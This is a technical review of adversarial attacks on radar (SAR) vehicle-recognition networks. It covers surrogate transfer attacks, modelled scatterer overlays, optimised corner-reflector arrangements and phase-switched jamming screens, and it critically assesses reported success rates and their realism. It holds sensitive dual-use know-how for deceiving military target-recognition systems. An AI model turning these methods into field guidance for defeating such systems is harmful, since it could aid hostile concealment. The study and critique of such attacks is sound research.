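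The comparison with rival attacks deserves some suspicion, because the ranking may depend largely on the settings. PGD with full access averaged only 73.0 percent success, barely more than the 69.8 percent of the one-step method, whereas it fooled the ResNet-18 of Peng and colleagues almost every time. Zhang and colleagues give no numbers for the rivals' pixel limit or the warp's displacement limits. The image quality they report for the one-step method (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.24 dB) corresponds to a typical change of seven grey levels, which should be ample for an attacker who has the network's weights. The same calculation gives about eight levels for the warp, although the warp scores better than its rivals on two other measures of visual similarity. All the reported success rates are white-box, so they do not show whether a warp computed on one network fools another.

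The warp used by Zhang and colleagues stretches the speckle of the grass around a vehicle, an effect that no object placed beside the vehicle produces. They call producing the warp physically "challenging" and suggest that deceptive jamming, in which a transmitter sends the radar false echoes, might one day achieve it.

### Attacks computed on simulated images

Most transfer experiments give the attacker a large advantage, because his surrogate and the victim (the network he wants to fool) have learned from the same MSTAR images, even if their architectures differ. A real attacker would rarely have his opponent's radar data, but he knows his own vehicles and could simulate radar images of them. Peng and colleagues tested this case in 2024 by training the surrogates on simulated images and the victims on measured ones.

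Peng and colleagues used SAMPLE, a dataset from the US Air Force Research Laboratory with 1,345 pairs of images. Each pair has a measured and a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same direction. The ten vehicles include American tanks and trucks and Soviet designs, seen from azimuths of 10 to 80 degrees and elevations of 14 to 17 degrees. Peng and colleagues cropped the images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained eleven classifiers on the measured ones, nine of them convolutional networks and two Transformers. Ten of the classifiers labeled every measured image correctly, and the other labeled 99.8 percent correctly. Because they had been trained on all of these images, their scores don't show how well they would do on new ones. The attacks were on the same images.

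The surrogates, a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a ConvNeXt, recognised more than 99.9 percent of the simulated images but only 66.5, 58.3 and 45.6 percent of the measured ones, respectively. For each pair, Peng and colleagues computed a perturbation on the simulated image, added it to the measured image, and checked whether the victim still classified it correctly. With PGD on the ResNet-18, the average success rate fell from 51.9 percent for a surrogate trained on measured data to 25.0 percent for one trained on simulated data. The success rate of the translation-invariant attack fell from 78.7 to 42.5 percent. For all six attacks in this comparison, the success rate fell by at least 40 percent in relative terms.

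To recover some of the loss, Peng and colleagues tried to make the surrogate's gradient point in the same direction as the victim's. The attacker can't compute the victim's gradient, so they use a substitute that needs only simulated images. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the original surrogate on a simulated image, $g^*(x)$ that of a modified surrogate, and $n$ random noise. The substitute is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(g^*(x+n),\, g^*(x)\big) + \cos\big(g^*(x),\, g(x)\big)\Big]$$

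where $\cos$ measures how closely two directions agree. A high first term means that the gradient keeps its direction when the image changes a little, as it does between simulation and measurement. The second term keeps the modified surrogate close to the original, whose gradient already agrees slightly with the victims' on most image pairs. Peng and colleagues first fine-tune the surrogate's weights for a steadier gradient, then search for a smoother activation function and a different balance between the network's layers and the connections that bypass them. They call the whole procedure the transferability estimation attack (TEA).

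Across a hundred random variants of the ResNet-18, the substitute had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual success against the victims, rising to 0.94 after fine-tuning. The table gives PGD's success rate in percent for five of the victims and for the average.

| Surrogate and its training data | AConvNet | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt | Swin Transformer | Vision Transformer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
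| ResNet-18, measured | 51.5 | 99.6 (white-box) | 42.0 | 28.6 | 60.5 | 51.9 |
| ResNet-18, simulated | 22.1 | 19.9 | 44.3 | 29.6 | 32.9 | 25.0 |
| ResNet-18, simulated, with TEA | 44.5 | 35.6 | 67.6 | 64.2 | 62.0 | 47.4 |
| ConvNeXt, measured | 30.6 | 33.1 | 99.9 (white-box) | 100.0 | 59.0 | 53.4 |
| ConvNeXt, simulated | 25.2 | 14.6 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 58.3 | 39.0 |
| ConvNeXt, simulated, with TEA | 36.6 | 24.4 | 89.4 | 86.8 | 79.9 | 52.7 |

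The averages exclude only the white-box cases. With TEA, the simulated surrogates nearly match plain PGD on measured data. The best simulated result in the main comparisons was 58.3 percent, while the best attacks on measured data reached almost 80 percent.

Success rates also varied widely between victims, which the averages don't show. Perturbations from the simulated ConvNeXt fooled the Swin Transformer on 81.0 percent of the images and the ResNet-18 on 14.6 percent. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network whose designers borrowed heavily from the Swin Transformer, so the resemblance between surrogate and victim may matter more here than whether either is convolutional. An attacker who doesn't know the victim network can't tell which of these rates to expect.

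A surrogate that recognises measured images well doesn't necessarily produce effective perturbations. Training the ResNet-18 with added noise raised its accuracy on measured images from 66.5 to 90.9 percent but lowered the success rate of its perturbations from 25.0 to 17.6 percent. After the full TEA procedure, the surrogate recognised only 46.8 percent of the measured images, but its perturbations succeeded on 45.2 percent (an average over five runs). Judging an adversary's prospects by the surrogate's accuracy could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate them.

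Peng and colleagues also degraded the simulated training data with speckle or blur, which did little harm. Training the surrogate and victim models on different random 70 percent subsets noticeably reduced transfer, though TEA still helped. They suspect that the target's electromagnetic structure matters most, and that an attacker might manage with cruder simulations than theirs.

To connect the study to physical attacks, Peng and colleagues combined TEA with the scattering-model attack of 2022. They computed three modelled scatterers on each simulated image, transferred them to the measured image, and tested 100 images on four victim models. Average success rose from 26.25 to 35.25 percent. Each model was fooled by 7 to 13 more images, but all four were tested on the same 100 images, so the four results are not independent. The paper gives no success rate for three scatterers of similar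 strength placed at random, so it is hard to say how much of the 26.25 percent comes from the optimisation. Peng and colleagues also write, but did not test, that jamming equipment such as a phase-switched screen, a surface whose reflection can be switched electronically, could produce the digital perturbations.

The attacker in this study needs no measured data to compute the perturbation, but still needs the measured image to add it to. The attacker also has a matching simulated image for every measured one, aligned with it and simulated from the same viewing direction. Peng and colleagues argue that an adversary could learn the viewing geometry from intelligence and from the radar's own signals. They propose next to introduce mismatches in the imaging algorithm, the geometry and the types of vehicle, which would test how much the pairing helps.

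Published follow-ups are hard to find. In their review, Lemeire and colleagues mention the study's method as a way to bring a surrogate closer to its target. Among other recent work, *MAS-PD* attacks Transformer classifiers, which earlier work had neglected in favour of convolutional ones. In *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition*, Zheng, Han and colleagues try to make the unknown network output a class the attacker chooses, which is harder than causing just any error.

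These attacks show that the classifiers are fragile when an attacker can edit their input, and the transfer results show that the attacker doesn't always need the target model's weights or training data. But an attacker who can edit the input could also replace the image of the tank with one of an empty field, so keeping the perturbation small matters mainly if somebody checks the images. The success rates don't directly estimate what an adversary beside the vehicle could achieve, because none of the perturbations started as a change to the scene.

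## Adding modelled scatterers to recorded images

An attacker who can't edit the image file can still search by computer for objects that might mislead the network. He describes a possible object with a few numbers, computes how the radar would image it, and adds the result to a recorded image of his vehicle. He then adjusts the numbers until the network assigns the wrong class. Peng and colleagues credit the first attempt to Dang and colleagues, who in 2021 fooled a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on 42 percent of images in a two-class task. Later work builds mostly on the Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA), which Peng and colleagues published in 2022. The objects exist only in software, and Ruan and colleagues class the method as pseudo-physical.

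### Seven numbers for one scatterer

When the wavelength is much shorter than the object, the object's echo is close to the sum of the echoes from a few separate parts, such as corners, edges and curved surfaces. Gerry, Potter and colleagues (1999), in *A parametric model for synthetic aperture radar measurements*, gave a formula for the echo of one such part, now known as the attributed scattering centre model. They wanted a compact description of measured targets for recognition and data compression. In the version that Peng and colleagues use, a scattering centre seen at frequency $f$ and azimuth $\phi$ returns

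$$E(f,\phi) = A\Big(\frac{jf}{f_c}\Big)^{\alpha} \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{j4\pi f}{c}(x\cos\phi + y\sin\phi)\Big)\,\mathrm{sinc}\Big(\frac{2\pi f}{c}L\sin(\phi-\bar\phi)\Big)\,e^{-2\pi f\gamma\sin\phi}$$

where $f_c$ is the centre frequency, $\mathrm{sinc}(u) = \sin(u)/u$, and $\phi$ is measured from the middle of the synthetic aperture.

The amplitude $A$ sets the scatterer's brightness, and its position affects only the phase of the signal. The phase changes faster with frequency when the scatterer is further away (larger $x$), and faster with the radar's movement when it is further to the side (larger $y$). The imaging step uses these two rates to recover the position.

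The exponent $\alpha$ describes how the strength of the echo changes with frequency. It takes one of five values between −1 and 1, depending on the scatterer's shape, such as 0 for a sphere and 1 for a corner reflector. It has little effect in an MSTAR image because the frequency varies by only 3 percent either side of the centre, so even $\alpha = 1$ changes the strength of the samples by at most 3 percent. The factor $j^{\alpha}$ shifts the phase of the whole response by a constant, which disappears when the processor takes the magnitude. The parameter $\gamma$, which lets a small scatterer fade slightly from one side of the aperture to the other, also has little effect. Within the limits that Peng and colleagues set, it changes the samples by about 5 percent at most. When they varied either parameter on finished adversarial scatterers, the fooling rate stayed the same. An attacker therefore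 doesn't need to control the exact material or shape of a small reflector, as long as it is bright enough and in the right place.

A scatterer of length $L$ appears in the image as a bar of that length in azimuth, blurred by the point spread function, because the Fourier transform of a sinc function is a box. Making the bar longer at the same amplitude spreads its energy over more pixels and makes it dimmer. The orientation $\bar\phi$ is the direction from which the radar faces the bar squarely. If that direction lies outside the range of angles covered by the image, the middle of the bar fades and leaves two faint points at its ends. Rigling and Moses show in *GTD-based Scattering Models for Bistatic SAR* that this happens because the numerator of the flat-surface formula is the sum of the responses of two point scatterers, one at each end.

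To turn the formula into a picture, the attacker evaluates it for a grid of frequencies and angles and adds up the complex responses of all his scatterers. These samples lie on a slice of a ring, with frequency as the radius, but the fast Fourier transform needs a rectangular grid. He therefore resamples them to the coordinates

$$f_x = f\cos\phi, \qquad f_y = f\sin\phi$$

MSTAR's aperture is three degrees, so the slice is already almost rectangular and no sample has to move by much more than one grid step. A weighting function, zero-padding and an inverse Fourier transform then produce a complex image, whose magnitude is the patch added to the recorded picture.

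### Two corner reflectors compared

A trihedral consists of three metal plates that meet at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A dihedral has two such plates. In the formula, they differ only in the length parameter, which is zero for a trihedral. In a single MSTAR image, a trihedral appears as a compact spot and a dihedral as a short bar.

The trihedral and the dihedral differ much more as the radar moves. Rigling and Moses model both by combining simpler parts, a right angle and a flat surface. A right angle sends the wave back to the radar from any direction within its 90-degree opening, while a flat surface does so only when the radar faces it squarely. A trihedral acts as a right angle in both azimuth and elevation. A dihedral standing on the ground with its fold horizontal acts as a right angle in elevation but as a flat surface in azimuth. When they compared their formulas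 with an electromagnetic simulation at 10 GHz, the angle and width of the main peaks agreed well, but some sidelobes did not.

In the model, the response of a dihedral 1 m long falls to zero when the radar is $\lambda/2L$ off the dihedral's normal, which is 0.9 degrees at MSTAR's wavelength. Each MSTAR image covers about three degrees of azimuth, and consecutive images are about one degree apart, so the dihedral would appear as a bright bar in about three of the roughly 360 images around the vehicle. A trihedral would stay visible over tens of degrees.

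### The search for scatterers that fool the network

SMGAA starts each search with a hundred random proposals. For every scatterer in a proposal, it picks a type, such as trihedral or cylinder, and fixes the parameters that define that type. It places the scatterer on a pixel labelled as vehicle or shadow in SARBake, a published map of the MSTAR images. It chooses the other parameters at random within set limits.

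The imaging step is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate whether raising each parameter would increase the network's loss. SMGAA changes the parameters in the direction that increases the loss, in steps of random length. A plain search like this tends to get stuck, for instance when a scatterer must cross a harmless part of the image to reach a better place. SMGAA therefore also accepts about half of the steps that fail to increase the loss, and it adapts the typical step length to the steps that have worked. It stops after 90 rounds, or earlier if the network's confidence in the true class drops below 10 percent, and keeps the best of the hundred proposals.

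One modelled scatterer fooled eight convolutional networks on an average of 53.7 percent of the 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight had classified correctly. The average rose to 77.1 percent with two scatterers and 87.2 percent with three. With one scatterer, the rates ranged from 39.5 percent for MobileNetV2 to 67.3 percent for AlexNet.

These rates apply only when the attacker has full access to the network and runs a new search for every image. When Peng and colleagues optimised three scatterers on one network and tested the resulting images on another, the average fooling rate fell to 25.7 percent. The attacker also doesn't choose which wrong class the network outputs. Images of a given vehicle mostly ended up in two to five other classes, and the fooling rate counts a tank mistaken for another tank the same as a tank mistaken for a truck.

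In smaller experiments on 100 images, Peng and colleagues ran the attack separately for each type of scatterer. Long types, such as dihedrals and cylinders, averaged 57.5 percent. The average for compact types, such as trihedrals and spheres, was lower by "35.1%", which seems to mean percentage points and would put them at about 22 percent. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of pixels that a long scatterer changes. But their limits on orientation make every long scatterer face the radar to within a degree and a half. The attack therefore does much better with objects that somebody would have to aim very precisely at a passing aircraft than with objects that would work without aiming.

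The results also depend on how bright a scatterer is allowed to be. In the main experiments, no scatterer could be brighter than the brightest point of the vehicle. Raising this limit by half a decibel, about 6 percent in amplitude, increased the average for a single scatterer from 45.6 to 69.0 percent, and at 1.5 decibels it reached 79.3 percent. Peng and colleagues explain that dividing an image by its maximum lets one strong scatterer dim the whole vehicle. But a scatterer that doesn't overlap the vehicle and exceeds the old maximum by 6 percent would dim the vehicle by only 6 percent. The dimming is much stronger if the scatterer lands on a bright part of the vehicle, because their method adds the two magnitudes and the sum can be twice the old maximum. In a real image, the two echoes could equally well partly cancel, so this jump probably overstates what half a decibel would gain in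 the field.

### Noise and filters

Ordinary processing of a radar image may remove small perturbations. Peng and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the attacked images or smoothing them before classification. A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and a median filter replaces it with the neighbourhood's middle value. The table gives the fooling rates, in percent, averaged over the eight networks.

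| Attack | No treatment | Noise | Gaussian filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGAA, one scatterer | 53.7 | 53.7 | 43.0 | 40.1 |
| SMGAA, three scatterers | 87.2 | 86.8 | 70.4 | 62.7 |
| PGD, all pixels | 42.4 | 30.2 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| PGD, few pixels | 65.6 | 64.9 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| DeepFool | 96.1 | 30.5 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.8 | 19.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Speckle-variant attack | 80.0 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 69.2 |

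DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack look for the smallest change that fools the network. They succeed almost every time when the attacked images are not processed further, and almost never after smoothing. PGD restricted to a few pixels can make larger changes, which survive noise, but a median filter removes isolated bright pixels almost completely. The filters themselves do little harm to recognition. After Gaussian filtering, the networks misclassified only 0.2 percent of the images altered by the Carlini and Wagner attack, so the filter itself can account for hardly any of the remaining errors.

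This is the most direct evidence in the field that small pixel perturbations are fragile. It is less informative about physical scatterers because of the speckle-variant attack in the last row. That attack changes pixels without a scattering model, but it smooths its gradient over a wide window, so its pattern varies slowly from pixel to pixel. It kept 96 percent of its success under the Gaussian filter, whereas the single scatterer kept 80 percent. A perturbation evidently survives filtering if it is smooth and large enough, whether or not an object could produce it.

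The perturbation budgets also favoured the scatterers. To make the comparison fair, Peng and colleagues limited the change that all-pixel PGD could make at any pixel to the average change that the scatterers caused over the whole image. For one scatterer this limit was about 0.8 grey levels out of 255, while the added noise had a typical size of 2.6 levels. The scatterer itself concentrates nearly all its energy on about 50 of the 7,744 pixels and typically changes those by around a hundred levels, so it would have been surprising if the PGD perturbation had outlasted it under noise. In the comparisons on simulated and measured images described earlier, PGD had a limit of 16 levels, and a perturbation of that size would presumably withstand this amount of noise better.

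Peng and colleagues also shifted finished scatterers to test how accurately an attacker would have to place them. The attack on AConvNet tolerated small shifts, more of them in azimuth than in range, because a bar that extends in azimuth still covers most of the same pixels after moving along it. This tolerance is measured in pixels, which are 17 to 20 cm wide. Because the test added magnitudes instead of complex values, it could not detect sensitivity to shifts of a few millimetres, which change the phase of a real echo.

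### Keeping the scatterers on the vehicle

SMGAA works better when its scatterers start on the vehicle or in its shadow. In an experiment with one scatterer and 100 images, starting there fooled the networks on an average of 45.6 percent of the images, compared with 34.0 percent for starting anywhere in the image and 20.9 percent for starting in the background. On AConvNet, the successful positions were mainly in shadowed areas and on the sides of the vehicle. Peng and colleagues suspect that the networks rely on the target's structure and that a bright spot in the shadow disrupts it.

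In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) objected to placing scatterers on the ground in a radar shadow, because no pulse reaches them there. They gave two further reasons to keep scatterers on the vehicle. The shadow changes position and shape with the direction of the radar, so a place in the shadow on one pass may be outside it on the next. Scatterers on the ground are also left behind when the vehicle moves.

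Their On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA) uses the same scattering model but adds a reward for staying on the vehicle. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of pixels that belong to the vehicle according to SARBake. A scatterer at position $p$ gets the score

$$S(p) = \min\Big(\sum_{q\in\mathcal{M}} \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),\; S_{\max}\Big)$$

and the attack maximises the network's loss plus a multiple of the average score. Each vehicle pixel contributes a small hill of width $\sigma$. The cap $S_{\max}$ cuts the hills down to a plateau, so all places on the vehicle score the same and the scatterer can move freely among them in search of a higher loss. At the edge, the score drops and its gradient pulls the scatterer back. Ye and colleagues chose hills less than half a pixel wide, which makes the edge of the plateau very steep. A scatterer that strayed several pixels away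 would feel practically no pull, so the method depends on starting every scatterer on the vehicle, as they do.

They tested OTSA on eight convolutional networks and one graph neural network, which treats parts of the image as connected nodes. From the MSTAR test images that all nine classified correctly, they drew ten images per class. As a baseline, they ran SMGAA on the same 100 images, removed every scatterer that landed off the vehicle, and checked whether the network was still fooled. By this measure, OTSA had clearly higher success rates with one, two and three scatterers.

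That comparison is with an attack that lost some or all of its scatterers after the search. If SMGAA had placed its only scatterer in the shadow, the network received the original image, which it had already classified correctly. The result shows that an attacker who must stay on the vehicle should include this restriction in the search. Measuring how much the restriction lowers the success rate would require a comparison with SMGAA's complete set of scatterers. A perfect search without the restriction would do at least as well as one with it, because it could still choose any position on the vehicle. Since so many of SMGAA's successful positions lie in shadow, the reduction may well be large.

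OTSA removes the scatterers that would be hidden from the radar, but moving the rest onto the vehicle creates a new difficulty because they now lie among strong echoes, where phase matters most. Ye and colleagues add real-valued images, as SMGAA does, so their scatterers can only brighten the vehicle.

The model also leaves out height, because it places scatterers on a flat map. With the radar at 15 degrees above the horizon, an object on a roof 2.5 m high appears about 65 cm closer to the radar than an object at ground level directly below, a difference of three to four pixels. An attacker would have to work out which point on the vehicle corresponds to a given pixel, and some pixels might have no suitable surface. Ye and colleagues propose a three-dimensional scattering model as future work. They also state that they considered only fixed viewing directions and stationary vehicles.

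### Related attacks

Despite its name, SAR Sticker inserts a specially made pattern into part of a greyscale image rather than attaching anything to a vehicle. Ruan and colleagues list it among the digital attacks. Two other methods, ASC-STA and SCMA, extract the vehicle's own scattering centres from the image and alter them instead of adding new ones. This is closer to changing the vehicle's surface than to placing objects beside it, but Ruan and colleagues still count both methods as pseudo-physical because they work on the finished image.

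*A Physically Realizable Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Target Recognition Model* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines two kinds of perturbation. One alters a small area of the vehicle where the network's attention is highest. The other computes the images of scatterers from a scattering model and searches for the best positions for them in the background. Together they fooled five recognition networks on about 90 percent of the images. Open ground is a sensible place for a reflector, since it is visible to the radar and phase matters little there. But SMGAA did worst when its scatterers started in the background, and only the background part of the combined attack uses a scattering model, so the 90 percent does not measure what reflectors on the ground could achieve alone. The label "physical" has become common in this literature, and *SAR-PAA* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025)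 also presents its method as a "physically adversarial attack approach".

### What the overlay leaves out

A real object blocks the radar signal as well as reflecting it, but an overlay adds only the bright spot. With the radar 15 degrees above the horizon, a box half a metre high casts a shadow almost 2 m long, which appears in an MSTAR image as a dark strip about ten pixels long. The shadow could fall across the vehicle or across ground that the network uses to identify the vehicle's outline. An object fixed to the vehicle also hides whatever is behind it, possibly including a scattering centre that helped the network recognise the vehicle. Leaving out these effects does not necessarily make the attack look more effective than it would be in practice, because a shadow in an unusual place could confuse the network further.

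The model also adds up the echoes of separate objects as if each stood alone. A reflector close to a tank's side can form new corners with the hull and the ground. Part of the pulse then bounces from one surface to another before it returns, and because this path is longer, the processor places the extra echo further from the radar than either surface. A sum of scattering centres omits this echo. The approximation is therefore best for isolated reflectors on open ground and worst for objects attached to the vehicle, which are the ones OTSA is designed for.

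A more serious assumption is that the attacker already has the image. SMGAA and OTSA both compute the scatterers for one recorded image and then test them on that same image. In the field, the attacker would have to place the objects before the radar flew past. He would need to predict the viewing direction closely enough to aim a dihedral, and also predict the pattern of bright points on the vehicle, which changes when the viewing direction shifts by a degree or two.

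The noise test doesn't settle this point, because it adds small independent values to the finished image, whereas a second pass from a slightly different angle changes the speckle on the grass and the relative brightness of the vehicle's parts. A better test would compute the scatterers for one MSTAR image, then add them to the images taken a few degrees away, with their positions, phases and strengths corrected for the new angle. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues ran such a test. The 87.2 percent figure for three scatterers therefore applies to an attacker who knows the network and has already seen the image. An attacker in the field would not automatically have either advantage, but could use reflectors much brighter than the vehicle, which SMGAA's main experiments did not allow.

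## Simulating the echo and focusing it into an image

An overlay is fitted to one recorded image and does not show how the same object would look from another angle. Several groups have therefore simulated the change in the radar signal, before the image is formed. They compute the signal that an object or device would send back to the antenna, run it through the radar's processing, and give the resulting image to the network. None of these studies placed an object or device in front of a real radar.

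Focusing is linear, so adding the echoes before focusing gives the same result as adding the complex images afterwards. Starting from the echo helps because it provides a physical rule for how the perturbation changes as the radar moves. For a device that alters its echo over time, the simulation is also needed to determine where its energy appears in the image.

### Reflectors that must work from every side

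Lemeire and colleagues published the most detailed study of passive reflectors in November 2025 as SAAIPAA and revised it in 2026 as SAIPAS. Their attacker places trihedral reflectors, made of square plates 30 cm wide, on and around a vehicle without knowing which direction the radar will image it from.

A pulse can bounce off one, two or all three plates before it leaves a reflector. Counting each order of plates separately, there are three single, six double and six triple bounces, or fifteen paths. The triple bounces keep the reflector bright over a wide range of directions. For each path, the model follows the wave like a ray of light between mirrors until it reaches the last plate. It then computes the electric current induced on the part of that plate the wave illuminates, and adds up the radiation that this current sends towards the radar. The calculation builds on a 1995 model whose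 predictions agreed closely with measurements of real reflectors. That agreement supports the reflector model, but not the later steps of the simulation.

Each reflector's echo is a copy of the transmitted chirp, scaled by the computed amplitude and delayed by the travel time, which changes from pulse to pulse along the flight path. Lemeire and colleagues keep the horizontally polarised part, as MSTAR's radar did, then demodulate the signal and focus it with the range-Doppler algorithm. This gives an image of the reflectors alone, which they add to an MSTAR image taken from the same direction.

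The paper does not state explicitly whether the images it adds are complex or magnitude images. It justifies the addition by the linearity of the processing, which holds only for complex images. But it also describes magnitude detection as the last step in forming an image, without saying whether the addition comes before or after that step. If magnitudes were added, the reflectors can only brighten the vehicle, as in the overlays of Peng and colleagues, and the fooling rates are probably a little too high. If complex values were added, the phase between reflector and vehicle is close to random from one image to the next, because nobody knows the vehicle's position in an MSTAR image to within a few millimetres. This random phase would be a fair imitation of conditions in the field.

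MSTAR's vehicles are only roughly centred in their images, so a reflector drawn at a fixed offset from the middle of the frame would appear to move around on the vehicle from one image to the next. To correct for this, Lemeire and colleagues rotate all the images of a vehicle at one incidence angle to the same heading and average them to get the vehicle's outline. They fit a rectangle to the outline, then move the rectangle over each image until its radar-facing side covers the brightest pixels. MSTAR contains no true outlines to test the method against, so they checked the rectangles by eye. Any remaining errors shift the reflectors by a pixel or more, which makes the attack slightly harder than it would be with perfect alignment.

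### The search for one arrangement

The attacker wants a single arrangement that works from all directions. Let $\Theta$ stand for the thirteen adjustable numbers of a four-reflector arrangement and $s_\Theta$ for the reflectors themselves. If $O_n$ is the imaging chain for viewing direction $n$, the search looks for

$$\max_{\Theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\Big(f\big(O_n(S)+O_n(s_\Theta)\big),\, y\Big)$$

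This is the network's average loss over $N$ views. Lemeire and colleagues take about one view for every 10 degrees of azimuth at each incidence angle. For the 2S1 self-propelled gun, that is roughly 144 of its 1,164 images. They test the finished arrangement on the remaining images.

A genetic algorithm searches the possible arrangements. It keeps a population of them, combines the better ones, makes random changes, and repeats. It needs only the loss for each arrangement, not the gradient, so an attacker who could query a copy of the network and read its scores would not need its weights. With the same number of loss evaluations, three other search methods reached fooling rates of 35.0 to 48.6 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for the genetic algorithm before tuning and 69.1 percent after.

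The table lists the average fooling rates over the ten vehicle classes.

| Reflectors and what the attacker does | Average fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Four, optimised, 90 degrees apart in heading | 69.1 |
| Four, random positions and orientations, 90 degrees apart | 7.4 |
| Four, optimised, each with its own free heading | 47.3 |
| Four, optimised on views 90 degrees apart | 37.0 |
| Three, optimised, 120 degrees apart | 40.7 |
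| Eight, optimised | 82.2 |
| One, viewing direction known to within 45 degrees | 47.3 |
| One, viewing direction known exactly | 99.2 |

The random arrangements show, as Lemeire and colleagues conclude, that a conspicuous bright spot is not enough. But the gap of more than sixty points probably overstates the value of the search, because the random arrangements also had random tilts. If the tilts were spread evenly over the permitted range, more than 40 percent of the reflectors would have pointed too steeply upwards, in this model, to return anything to a radar 15 degrees above the horizon. Aiming all the reflectors sensibly might have doubled the number of images fooled, but only to about 15 percent. Reflectors with fixed, sensible orientations and optimised positions fooled 59.8 percent, so most of the success comes from where the reflectors stand.

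Letting the attacker choose each reflector's heading separately should not lower the rate, since the attacker could always choose headings 90 degrees apart and get 69.1 percent. The search reached only 47.3 percent, so it missed better arrangements that are known to exist. The other optimised rates in the table may therefore also be well below what a better search could achieve in the simulation with the same reflectors.

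Three reflectors together cover at most three quarters of the circle. Scaling the four-reflector rate by three quarters would give about 52 percent, but the measured rate is only 40.7 percent, for reasons that are not obvious. With eight reflectors, at least two are visible from any azimuth. The paper reports no random control for eight reflectors, and some of the extra success may come from having twice as much metal in view.

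For the 2S1, the arrangement fooled the network on 72.9 percent of the images used in the search and 71.0 percent of the others, so it evidently works beyond the views it was optimised on. But the other images were taken at the same incidence angles and within a few degrees of azimuth, so this tests only interpolation between known views. It does not test a radar looking down more steeply than any in the dataset, or a second vehicle of the same type with its hatches open.

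### What it is worth to know the viewing direction

In the last two rows of the table, the attacker has one reflector, points it to where he expects the radar to be, and optimises only its position, using a single image. If the radar comes from exactly that direction, the attack succeeds on 99.2 percent of the images, with each reflector tested on the same image used to optimise it.

In simulation, one visible reflector succeeds almost every time on a known image, but the rate drops to 47.3 percent when the actual direction may differ from the attacker's estimate by up to 45 degrees. Part of this drop is due to his method, which fits the reflector's position to one image despite the uncertainty. The four-reflector arrangement, which reaches 69.1 percent, suggests how much he could gain by fitting the position to many images. Usually only one of its reflectors is visible at a time, and that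 reflector has to cover about a quarter of the circle, the same range as 45 degrees to either side. The comparison is rough because the search for that arrangement was also longer and could adjust the tilt.

The 99.2 percent success rate means that nearly every image has some spot where a bright point changes the network's answer. Finding such a spot in one image is much easier than finding a place on a vehicle that works in a hundred images. According to Lemeire and colleagues, the earlier physical attacks, including those of Peng and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues, all optimise and test at a single viewing angle. Their high success rates are therefore comparable with the 99.2 percent, and are little guide to how well the same objects would work from other angles. No standard correction exists for this, and a method that uses long scatterers, such as dihedrals, would probably lose much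 more of its success at other angles than one that uses a trihedral.

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so an uncertainty of 45 degrees may be too pessimistic for a parked vehicle, but an aircraft can approach from any direction. Even an attacker who can predict the pass well knows less than the attacker in the last row of the table, who also has the recorded image of his vehicle, with its particular pattern of bright points.

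The first version of the paper reported fooling rates above 80 percent on two other networks and called them state of the art. The revision does not compare its results with those of other physical attacks, because each study models and limits its perturbations differently and "trivially high fooling rates may be achieved at the expense of realism". This reasoning seems right, and it applies to comparisons throughout this literature.

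### What the reflector simulation leaves out

Lemeire and colleagues list the main gaps in their method. Like the overlays, the simulation leaves out obstruction and bounces between a reflector and the hull. It also assumes a straight flight path and exact placement. The search does not account for which places on a vehicle are usable, so it could put a reflector where it blocks a sensor or a moving part. If the vehicle moves relative to its background, the arrangement is no longer optimal and somebody has to realign it.

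Ignoring obstruction by the vehicle may be the most serious of these simplifications. In the only arrangement the paper prints, for the 2S1, two reflectors face in opposite directions but stand on the same side of the vehicle's centre. The radar signal must therefore cross part of the vehicle to reach at least one of them. A reflector high on the roof might still receive the signal, but one on the ground would be in shadow. The model doesn't include reflector height, so it cannot distinguish these cases. For the quarter of the circle that this reflector covers, the simulated success could depend on a return that a real radar would never receive.

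A real 30 cm reflector beside a tank could also look considerably brighter or dimmer than one with the strength chosen for the simulation. Lemeire and colleagues drew the attacked images from the whole dataset, including images the classifier had trained on. Networks tend to be more confident about such images, so including them probably lowers the fooling rate somewhat.

### Surfaces that change their echo

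A corner reflector always appears where it stands. A phase-switched screen can appear somewhere else. The simplest kind reverses the phase of its reflection on command, which multiplies its echo by +1 or −1. If it switches back and forth $f_m$ times a second, the reflected pulse splits into copies whose frequencies are shifted up and down by $f_m$, with weaker copies at three times the shift, five times, and so on. The frequency of a chirp rises steadily with time, so a chirp with a shifted frequency looks almost exactly like one that has arrived earlier or later. The matched filter can't tell the difference and places the copy at the wrong distance, off by

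$$\Delta r = \frac{c f_m}{2K}$$

where $K$ is again the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises. A change of phase from pulse to pulse has the same effect in azimuth, where the radar's motion produces the second, slower chirp. A screen in the open can therefore put bright points into the shadow of a vehicle, where no passive object on the ground could.

The screen can still produce only certain patterns. With only two opposite phases, it creates copies in equally strong pairs, one on either side of the screen, so the attacker can't create one without the other. The weaker copies also have fixed relative strengths. A surface with many phase settings can make the copies on one side stronger, but it is harder to build.

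To place a copy using the formula, the attacker must know $K$ accurately. If his estimate is off by 5 percent, a copy meant to appear 10 m away lands half a metre off, or about three MSTAR pixels. He also needs the pulse timing, because the phase of each copy depends on where the screen is in its cycle when the pulse arrives. If that point varies irregularly from pulse to pulse, the azimuth filter cannot add the copies in phase and spreads them into a streak.

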